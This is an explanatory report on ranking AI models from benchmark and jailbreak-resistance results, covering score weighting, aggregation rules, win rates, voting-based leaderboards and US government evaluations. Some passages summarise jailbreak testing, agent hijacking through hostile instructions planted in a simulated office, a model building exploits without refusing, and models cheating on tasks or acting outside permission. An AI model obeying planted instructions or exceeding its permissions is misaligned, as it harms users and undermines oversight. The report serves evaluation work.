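# Ranking AI models from capability and jailbreak test results

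## What a ranking of AI models needs

A ranking of AI models orders AI systems by their test results. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies consult rankings before buying access to a model, regulators use them to decide which models to examine more closely, and developers use them to compare their own models with others. The best-known rankings measure capability, meaning how well a model does tasks such as answering science questions or repairing software. Others measure how well a model's safeguards stop it from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself (model-level safeguards) and place others around it as filters or monitors (system-level safeguards). A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its safeguards should block.

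Statisticians face the same underlying problem when governments want a single number to compare countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to build such indices and cites a review of more than 160 of them. Most of its advice also applies to AI models. Methods for testing AI are less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft guide to benchmark testing.

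### Three kinds of measurement

A comparison can draw on capability scores, jailbreak resistance and counts of failure modes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, measured all three for a single model in its July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it.

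One of CAISI's capability tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions written by PhD-level experts in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2's capability score on this test is 91.4%, the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

To measure jailbreak resistance, CAISI gave each model 30 malicious requests about hacking, first unmodified and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for that model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the jailbreak succeeds. The resistance score is 100% minus the ASR, so higher is better. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, because a model can comply with a jailbroken request without giving any useful information.

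A failure mode is a distinct way a model goes wrong, such as cheating on a task or acting outside its permission. CAISI's example is agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. CAISI planted hostile instructions in the data of a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and counted how often the agent carried them out. The user in this test asks for nothing harmful, so a test of whether models refuse harmful requests would not detect this problem.

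Guidance for evaluators tends to treat these measurements separately. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover safeguard testing and refers readers elsewhere for the difficulties specific to testing agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, which is the first step in ranking models.

### What makes two results comparable

A test score measures a model in a particular set-up. The table lists what an evaluator must record before anyone can compare two scores, with CAISI's entries as an example.

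| What to record | Example from CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests |
|---|---|
| Model version | A compressed version (FP8) of GLM-5.2, run on CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Reasoning setting | Maximum thinking |
| Safeguards on or off | System-level safeguards off for US models in capability tests, on in safeguard tests; none added to GLM-5.2 |
| Test software | The standard agent program in Inspect, a testing framework |
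| Attempt budget | Best of 30 public jailbreaks per model; for capability, limits such as 1 million weighted tokens (units of text) |
| Judge and its error rate | Other AI models as graders; no error rate published |
| Number of tasks | 30 malicious hacking requests; 489 software repair problems |
| Uncertainty | A margin on each capability score, such as 75.3 ± 2.0 |

Small differences in these entries change scores by more than the gap between many models. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and CAISI thinks the likely causes are its system prompt, agent software and token budget. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt format that its developer supplied. The difference between CAISI's score for one model and a developer's own score for another therefore partly reflects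 differences in test set-up.

A jailbreak result can depend heavily on the attempt budget, which is how many tries, how much time or how much money the attacker gets. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator could therefore correctly report a success rate of 5% for one try or 92% for 50 tries on the same model.

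The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success, and it can make different kinds of mistake on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. For the second system, it recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes. Because the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, the record needs the rates of both kinds of error for each model. The paper also sets out further conditions that must be met before attack success rates can be compared.

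CAISI switched the US models' system-level safeguards off for capability tests, to measure the most the models could do, and on for safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. Both choices make sense, but a table that puts the two scores side by side combines the capability of one configuration with the jailbreak resistance of another, and the public cannot obtain a product that has both.

A ranking also needs to account for chance. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on GPQA Diamond and Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the US company Anthropic, scored 90.9, each with a margin of error of 2.0, so these scores are too close to rank the two models. It also matters which kind of accuracy the margin applies to. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is an estimate for the wider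 population of similar questions. A buyer normally wants the generalised figure, since the buyer's own questions are not on the test. NIST estimated it for 22 models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty.

### From test results to a common scale

Going from measurement to a decision takes seven steps: choose the tests, score the responses, normalise the scores, weight them, aggregate them, order the models and act on the ranking. Some of these steps already happen within a single benchmark. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks evaluation into selection, scoring and aggregation. The simplest case is ordinary accuracy, which uses every question, marks each answer 0 or 1 and takes the mean. A ranking repeats these steps with whole tests in place of questions.

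Three invented models serve as an example throughout. Model A scores 90 for capability and 50 for resistance, model B scores 60 and 90, and model C scores 76 and 72.

Those figures already depend on a choice of tests. The OECD advises people building an index to start from what they want to measure rather than from the data they have. GLM-5.2's resistance score, for example, would be high or low depending on which test was used. The model refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

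Normalisation puts scores with different units or ranges on a common scale. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that leading models cluster between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA, while scores on HumanEval, a programming test, run from 0.4 to 0.99. In a plain average, the test with the wider spread affects the ranking more.

The same thing happens in the example, even though both scores use a scale of 0 to 100. Resistance varies by 40 points across the three models and capability by only 30. A common remedy is min-max normalisation:

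normalised score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

This turns A's scores into 1 and 0, B's into 0 and 1, and C's into 0.53 and 0.55. The equal-weight means are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, so C ranks first. With equal-weight means of the raw scores, B ranks first.

Min-max has two weaknesses. First, it stretches small differences, including those that are only noise. The five models in CAISI's results table scored between 97.1 and 100 on one set of 30 mathematics problems, with margins of error of up to 1.2, and min-max would spread them over the whole range from 0 to 1. Second, it makes every score depend on which other models are on the list. If a weak model D, with a capability of 20 and a resistance of 50, joins the example, the lowest capability score falls from 60 to 20. B's normalised capability then rises from 0 to 0.57, and the means become 0.50 for A, 0.79 for B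 and 0.68 for C. D comes last, but adding it moves B above C although neither of those models has changed, which is called a rank reversal. The OECD handbook gives a more extreme example, in which countries earn points for their rank on each indicator and removing the last of four countries reverses the order of the other three.

Fixing the ends of the scale in advance keeps new models from changing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each result between a lower reference score, which the developers aimed to meet or exceed, and an upper one from a stronger model. However, the developers raised the upper reference as their work went on, and combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

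### Weights and aggregation

From here on, the example uses the raw scores. A measurement's weight is its share of influence on the combined score. The OECD calls all weights, including equal ones, "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 70 for A, 75 for B and 74 for C, so B ranks first.

A buyer who cares more about capability might give it 70% of the weight and resistance 30%. A then scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78, B scores 69 and C scores 74.8. This moves A from last to first and B from first to last. A small change in the weights can also change the leader: B leads when capability has less than about 53% of the weight, C leads between about 53% and 61%, and A leads above that.

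In most real rankings, only some positions depend on the weights, and recomputing the ranking with different weights shows which ones. The OECD handbook applies five weighting methods to a technology index for 23 countries. Finland comes first or joint first every time, while Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which ranks language models by how far a prompt shifts their register, reports a similar check. The same four models stay at the top under every rule tried, but the order of the top three depends on the weights.

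Weights can also slip in through the list of tests. CAISI's capability table has nine tests in four subject areas, and three of the nine are in mathematics. A plain average over the tests would give mathematics a third of the weight, an average over the areas a quarter. (CAISI does neither; it uses item response theory, a statistical model that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together.)

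An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the weighted measurements into one score or order. The arithmetic mean is one rule. Another is the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. A gets √(90 × 50) = 67.1, B gets √(60 × 90) = 73.5 and C gets √(76 × 72) = 74.0. C is now first, although the weights have not changed. Ranking each model by the worse of its two scores also puts C first, by a much wider margin.

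| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 70 | 75 | 74 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, 70/30 for capability | 78 | 69 | 74.8 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 67.1 | 73.5 | 74.0 | C |
| Worse of the two scores | 50 | 60 | 72 | C |

### When a strength makes up for a weakness

The rules produce different rankings because they differ in how much a high score in one column can make up for a low score in the other. The OECD handbook calls this compensability.

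Model A's resistance is stuck at 50, and its developer wants to match model C by raising capability alone. Under the equal-weight arithmetic mean, C scores 74, so A would need a capability of 98, which is high but possible on a scale that ends at 100. Under the geometric mean, A would need 109, which is above the maximum. Under the worst-score rule, no capability score would help, because A's result would stay at 50 however high its capability rose.

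Under the arithmetic mean, the trade-off between capability and resistance is constant. With equal weights, gaining one point of capability offsets losing one point of resistance, and with 70/30 weights it offsets losing 2.3 points. Someone who chose 70/30 to express that capability is "more important" has also accepted that trade-off. Under the geometric mean, the trade-off depends on the model's scores. For A, losing one point of resistance lowers the overall score as much as losing 1.8 points of capability, because A's resistance is lower than its capability. For B, the equivalent loss is only about 0.7 points of capability. Training slides from the European Commission (2023) call the arithmetic case perfect substitutability and the geometric case partial substitutability.

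The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means grows as the scores become more uneven. In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

The choice of mean matters to developers who want to climb a ranking. Ten more points of either resistance or capability would raise A's arithmetic mean by 5. The extra resistance would raise its geometric mean by 6.4 points and the extra capability by 3.6, so under the geometric mean developers gain more by improving the weaker score.

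Both alternatives to the arithmetic mean have problems. The order under the geometric mean depends on where each scale has its zero. If the capability test were multiple choice with four options, guessing would earn 25 points, and an evaluator might reasonably subtract them. The geometric means would then be 57.0 for A, 56.1 for B and 60.6 for C, putting A ahead of B. The same subtraction doesn't change the order under the arithmetic mean. After min-max normalisation, A and B each have a zero in one column, so their geometric means are also zero, however good the other score is.

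The worst-score rule ignores all but a model's lowest score, so a model with 100 for capability and 71 for resistance would rank below one with 72 for both. It also assumes that 72 on a jailbreak test is as bad as 72 on a science test, and nothing in either test guarantees that.

### Ordering the models and acting on the order

Before ranking one model above another, evaluators need to compare the gap between their scores with its uncertainty. Suppose each resistance score in the example comes from 100 independent requests with one attempt each, and the capability scores are exact. The standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance, is then about 3 points for B's resistance and 4.5 for C's. B's equal-weight mean is 1 point higher than C's, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points. The two therefore belong in one tier, a group of models whose measured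 differences are too small or uncertain to order. C's 12-point lead over B under the worst-score rule is much less likely to be due to chance, so the choice of rule also affects how much testing a ranking requires.

The last step depends on who is choosing and what the model is for. A company that plans to offer a chatbot to the public could set a minimum resistance of 70 and take the most capable model that passes, which selects C over A without any need to weight the scores. A laboratory whose own staff use the model under supervision might accept A's lower resistance to get its higher capability. The resistance score may not apply at all to an open-weight model. CAISI points out that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those held up against jailbreak prompts. If B were open-weight, a regulator could learn from its resistance score of 90 how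 hard it is to misuse through prompting alone, but very little about how hard it is to misuse for someone prepared to modify it.

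## Capability leaderboards: weighted averages and win rates

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine capability tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the tests itself, publishes the weights and logs each change to its method. It released seven versions of the index between August and November 2026. Many of the models stayed the same, so comparing the versions shows how much a model's position depends on the choice of tests and weights. Other leaderboards, such as Stanford University's HELM and the voting site LMArena, use only wins and losses between models, so a model's position also depends on its opponents or on who votes.

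### The components of the Artificial Analysis index

Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, gives 25% of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The last column of the table shows how many index points a model gains for getting one more task right, which is each weight divided by the number of tasks.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
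|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for multi-week business projects | 15% | 91 | Not a percentage score |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automates work across simulated business apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes code in open-source projects | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work through a command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
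| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Runs scientific workflows through a command line | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves physics problems | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not inventing answers) | 15% | 3,000 | 0.003 for accuracy |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

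Most of these tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess that rises when a model's work beats other models' work. Three AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the judging, which Artificial Analysis intends as a protection against judges favouring their own family. To put the rating on the same scale as the percentages, the company uses a fixed formula:

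normalised score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

At a weight of 15%, a model needs 133 more Elo points to gain one index point. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead wins about 68% of comparisons. The divisor matters as much as the weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth two index points, although the published weight would still be 15%.

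Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, so models added later cannot change it. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of the results, points out that the rating on the website can still change. The average of a model's four category scores may therefore differ slightly from its official total. Mistral Large 4's category scores were 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, while its official total was 26.0.

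In some of the tests, a strength cannot make up for a weakness. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must stay true. FrontierCode gives no credit for a code change that fails any essential check. But the index combines the tests using an arithmetic mean, so a model that broke a guardrail in every AutomationBench-AA task would lose at most 5 index points and could regain them by solving 20 more of the 40 physics problems.

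The scoring rule also affects which models look strong within a single test. When Artificial Analysis added AutomationBench-AA in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit for unfinished tasks, close to Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. Astra completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of tasks. Artificial Analysis compared that stricter score with 32.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that the runners-up change with the scoring rule.

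Safeguards can also affect a model's score on a capability index. If every provider of a proprietary model blocks a test question, the model may lose the points, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. Some entries also combine two models. In its June results, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback", so that score is for a system that can switch to Opus 4.8.

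### How the September changes reordered the models

The index was at version 4.1.1 in August 2026. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 followed within days. It replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced 𝜏³-Banking, a customer-service test for agents, with AutomationBench-AA. Tests that were not in version 4.1.1 made up 40% of the weight in version 4.3.

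The company also changed the category weights. General tests rose from 18% to 30%, while agent tasks fell from 34% to 30% and coding and science each fell from 24% to 20%. The company wanted more realistic tasks, fewer tests on which leading models score near the maximum, and less opportunity for developers to tune models to known questions. To limit such tuning, it raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%.

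Scores under the two versions are available for several models. "Max" is the highest setting for how much reasoning a model does before answering.

| Model | Developer | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max, with fallback) | Anthropic | Above Muse Spark 1.3 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | About 61 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | Anthropic | No higher than Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 |
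| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Meta | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 61 | 47 |

The scores fell because the tests got harder, not because the models got worse. The Decoder's news report *New Artificial Analysis benchmark…* describes the same effect in January, when version 4.0 replaced version 3 and the top score fell from 73 to 50. A 53 in September and a 61 in August are therefore on different scales, and only the order and the gaps within each version can be compared.

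Two models that changed places are Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 ranked above Meta's model. Fable 5 was therefore level with it or below it. On version 4.3, Fable 5 was two points above it. (The Muse Spark entry that scored 62 was also in limited preview for Meta's partners. The version that other customers could use, at a lower reasoning setting, scored 61.)

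Astra moved further as the tests changed. OODA Loop's brief on the launch results, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, describes its performance on the index as "similar" to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 61. That would have put Astra slightly behind Muse Spark 1.3 and about two points behind Opus 5. On version 4.3, it was five points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 and two ahead of Opus 5. Its lead over Sol also grew with each change of tests, to four points on version 4.2 and then to the six points that Artificial Analysis was reporting by 9 September.

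The published component scores account for about half of that six-point lead. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Sol scored 39.9%, which adds 1.9 index points at the test's 10% weight. A five-point lead on GDP.pdf adds 0.5, and a lead of about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds roughly 0.6 under the current formula. All three tests were new to the index or new versions of old ones. Astra may well be better than Sol at the kind of work these tests contain, but the August index included too little of that work to show it.

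Version 5 dropped three tests, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt with revised versions. None of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 remains in its original form. On later pages, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 (*GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*) and Meta's model 37 (*Muse Spark 1.3*). Both scores appear to be on the version 5 scale. If so, Muse Spark went from leading Astra by about one point to trailing it by 20 in a few months.

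### Small changes in grading and weights

Leaderboard scores can also change when the tests and weights stay almost the same. In the minor update to version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and corrected the dataset and grader of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. That gain was larger than the gap between first and third place the day before the update, when Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) listed Opus 5 at 61, Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59.

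Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3, but a change in weights alone could put either one ahead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. Suppose both had exactly 53 on the index, and that someone changes this test's weight and scales the others to match. At 20%, Astra leads by 53.7 to 52.9. At zero, Fable 5.1 leads by 53.1 to 52.3. The order therefore depends on how much coding through a command line matters to the person choosing.

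The published totals are rounded to whole numbers, so either Astra or Fable 5.1 could have led by almost a point before rounding. If Terminal-Bench's weight is above about 21%, Astra leads regardless of the rounding. Removing Terminal-Bench puts Fable 5.1 ahead only if Astra's unrounded lead was less than about 0.7 points.

Sampling error makes the order even less certain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. If the tasks are a sample of a wider population of similar work, the standard error on Astra's 59.1% is between 3.5 and 6 points, depending on how often the three runs of a task agree. Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 suggests that it is better at this kind of work but does not settle the question. On the overall index the two belong in one tier, so a buyer could reasonably choose between them on something the index leaves out, such as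 cost. In the same results, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

### Win rates and irrelevant models

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) ranks models by mean win rate. For each pair of models, it calculates the share of tests on which one ranks above the other. A model's mean win rate is the average of these shares across all the other models. Because this method ignores the size of the differences, it can combine a test measured in seconds with one measured in percentages without normalisation. But a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30, and every model's score depends on which other models are included.

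In another invented example, models P and Q take three tests. P beats Q on the first two and loses on the third, so P has a win rate of 0.67 and Q has 0.33. Two weaker models, R and S, then join the comparison. Both lose to P and Q on the first two tests, but on the third they beat P and lose to Q.

| Model | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Wins against S | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
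| P | – | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |

P's win rate stays at 0.67, but Q's rises to 0.78 and Q takes first place, even though P still beats Q on two of the three tests. The order reverses because, on its one bad test, P now loses to three models instead of just Q. An average of raw scores would keep P and Q in the same order, because adding R and S doesn't change either model's scores.

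Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace this problem to a theorem about elections. They treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when voters only put candidates in order, no rule for merging those orders can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. For a benchmark with at least three tests and three models, the conditions are:

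- The rule produces a complete ranking whatever orders the tests give.
- If every test puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

The last condition, and the one that win rates violate, is independence of irrelevant alternatives. A benchmark developer could satisfy it by ranking models on a single test, but then that test would decide the whole ranking. The developer could also rank one model above another whenever it wins on more tests, but this can produce a cycle with no model in first place.

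Zhang and Hardt give their own example, with nine tests and three models. The first two models tie on win rate, and adding a fourth breaks the tie in favour of the second, although the first three keep the same relative order on every test. (The paper prints the first model's new win rate as 17/36, but its formula gives 16/36; the second model leads with 19/36 either way.) They found the same effect in real data from HELM, where models near the top of the accuracy ranking changed places when models from the bottom 80% were added to the top 20%.

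### Sensitivity and diversity

Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, because scores carry more information than rankings do. Zhang and Hardt tested these benchmarks with a different change that should not matter, mixing random labels into the answer keys of some tests. This shrinks the gaps between models on each altered test without changing their order.

The effect appears with models A, B and C from the earlier example if the judge of the jailbreak test decides 30% of cases by coin toss. A's resistance score stays at 50, B's falls from 90 to 78 and C's from 72 to 65.4. The order of the resistance scores is unchanged, but the equal-weight means become 70 for A, 69 for B and 70.7 for C, so B falls from first place to last. The judge's noise narrows the gaps between resistance scores, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight.

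The paper's measure of sensitivity is the largest change in rank that such irrelevant changes can produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and Hardt set it against diversity, meaning how much the tests disagree about the order of the models:

diversity = 1 − 12Σ ÷ (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tests and m the number of models. Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across all tests and the average total. Diversity is 0 when every test ranks the models in the same order. In the three-model example, the order is A, C, B by capability and B, C, A by resistance. Every model's ranks add up to 4, so Σ is 0 and diversity is 1, the maximum.

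Among seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, the more diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes. At one extreme, every test ranks the models in the same order, so the benchmark is perfectly stable. At the other, the benchmark ranks models at random. This trade-off is a problem for anyone ranking AI models, because people usually add a test to measure something the others miss. A new test that agrees with the old ones makes the ranking more stable but adds little information about which model is better at what.

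These sensitivity figures describe the worst case, since Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that would do the most damage. Models normally join a leaderboard because developers have released them, so most additions should reorder the top less. But how a leaderboard lists models can also affect win rates. For example, Artificial Analysis lists Astra at five reasoning settings. In a win-rate table, those entries would count as five opponents, and any model that is weak where Astra is strong would lose to it five times.

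### When several measures give a coherent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may never produce the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines when those combinations don't arise. It uses HELM data on 23 language models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and treats measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters.

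Gordienko and colleagues found that, on formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore beat the next on two of the three measures, forming a cycle. They searched through sets of three models and three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging ranks avoids cycles and gives the same order as mean win rate, but adding an irrelevant model can again change the order of the others. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Similar reversals appeared in 44 subjects.

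The paper then gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees that majority comparisons produce a consistent ranking. The first, single-peakedness, holds if the models can be placed along a line so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall in either direction from it. If models are ordered from small to large, for instance, speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end and value for money somewhere in the middle. The second, group separability, holds if every set of models can be divided into two groups so that each measure ranks all of one group above all of the other. The third, distance restriction, is more technical.

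Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that single-peakedness held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them, or 41%. This counters the pessimistic reading of Arrow's theorem, since an evaluator can test for the condition before publishing a ranking. However, the evaluator also has to give up win rates. The example with P, Q, R and S is single-peaked, with the models on a line in that order. P wins a majority of tests against every other model, so majority rule puts P first with or without R and S. On the same data, the order of P and Q under mean win rate depends on whether R and S are included.

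A consistent ranking may still be uninformative. Models A, B and C also satisfy the condition, because they can be placed on a line in the order A, C, B, with capability rising toward one end and resistance toward the other. But each model wins on one measure in every pairing, so majority rule produces only ties. The condition can also fail when a new model does not fit on the line, so an evaluator has to repeat the check whenever the list changes.

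### Ranking models from people's votes

LMArena collects comparisons from its users. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. To turn the votes into a ranking, LMArena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single quality score. The chance that model x beats model y depends only on the difference between their scores:

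chance that x beats y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of y − score of x))

LMArena chooses the scores that best fit the votes. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. Unlike a simple count of wins, the scores account for the strength of each opponent. LMArena shows models as tied when their margins of error overlap.

The formula doesn't account for differences between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models, a to f. Suppose 60% of users rank them from a to f, best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In every pair, the model nearer a wins 60% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f. If users try only the top three, those in the majority will find their favourite, but those in the minority will find only the three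 models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same pairwise win shares as the first, but in which each user's favourite is a, b or c. The top three serve this population well. Therefore, no method that uses only pairwise win shares can detect whether it has left out a large minority. To find out, LMArena would need to know which votes come from the same person or the same kind of user.

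Local stability is one way to define whether a ranking has left people out. A top-k list is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. For a top-three list, the limit is 33%. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so the list is not locally stable.

The researchers then simulated a population from LMArena's data, using the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories of prompt. Each simulated user's ranking varied around the ranking for their category. When users within a category agreed closely, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability at the top four and the top five. With more variation, it violated local stability only at the top five. With a great deal of variation, it did not violate it at all, because no large groups shared a favourite any longer. The researchers' own two alternative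 methods stayed stable throughout.

This is evidence that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but not that it affects LMArena's published top five. The simulation gives each user fixed preferences, whereas a real user may want one model for programming and another for letters. The mathematical guarantee for the alternative ranking is also weak. Its upper limit on the share of dissatisfied users is at least 64/k for a list of k models, which exceeds 100% for any list shorter than 64 models, so the support for the method comes from its results in simulations. LMArena also could not apply the method to its existing votes, because the method has to choose which pairs of models each user sees.

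A buyer with a specialised use would do better to look at the ranking for the relevant kind of prompt, because a model that comes sixth overall may be the favourite of a sizeable group with the same needs.

### What weights encourage developers to improve

Rankings also influence the next generation of models, because developers work on what raises their position. *Optimal Aggregation Mechanisms for AI Benchmarking and Platinum Benchmarks*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, treats this as a game in which a benchmark designer sets the weights and a laboratory then decides where to spend effort, knowing how much each improvement will raise its score. Giving every question equal weight encourages laboratories to work on questions that are trivial, have no social value or mostly measure noise. In the paper's analysis, the best weights depend on how valuable each capability is to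 society, how much effort it takes to improve and how precisely the test measures it.

These incentives can be uneven. In the Artificial Analysis index, solving one more CritPt physics problem adds 0.25 points, as much as correctly answering 25 more HLE-Diamond questions or 75 more AA-Omniscience questions. Whether that is sensible depends on how hard the problems are and how much people benefit from a model that can solve them. CritPt's hard subset also has only 40 problems, so its score is fairly imprecise despite its large weight. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is between 3.5 and 8 points, or up to 0.8 points on the index.

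The paper recommends giving more weight to what it calls platinum items, which are questions that precisely measure something socially valuable and are comparatively easy to improve on. It favours easier improvements because the same reward then produces more progress. Zhang and Hardt, by contrast, consider it a weakness of averages that they reward improvement on an easy test more than on a hard one. The two positions are compatible only if the test measures something worth having. If the easiest way to gain points is to train on similar questions, a larger weight will mainly lead to more of that training. Private tests reduce this risk but do not change which skills the weights reward.

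The Intelligence Index gives no weight to jailbreak resistance, so a developer gains no points by strengthening a model's safeguards and may lose some if the model starts refusing legitimate test questions. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index, which combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques, while still answering harmless ones. Developers can now raise a public score by improving safeguards, though that score doesn't affect their position on the capability leaderboard.

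## Government comparisons of Chinese and US models

CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models and compares them with US ones. In December 2025, it published eight separate test scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and left readers to weigh them. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) instead combined each model's scores into one number. In July, it evaluated GLM-5.2 and, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Kimi K3.

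CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, while DeepSeek had estimated three to six months. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

### How item response theory produces a score

CAISI's combined score comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. Each model is treated like a student and each task like an exam question. A model has an ability, θ, and a task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model succeeds depends only on the difference between them:

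p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))
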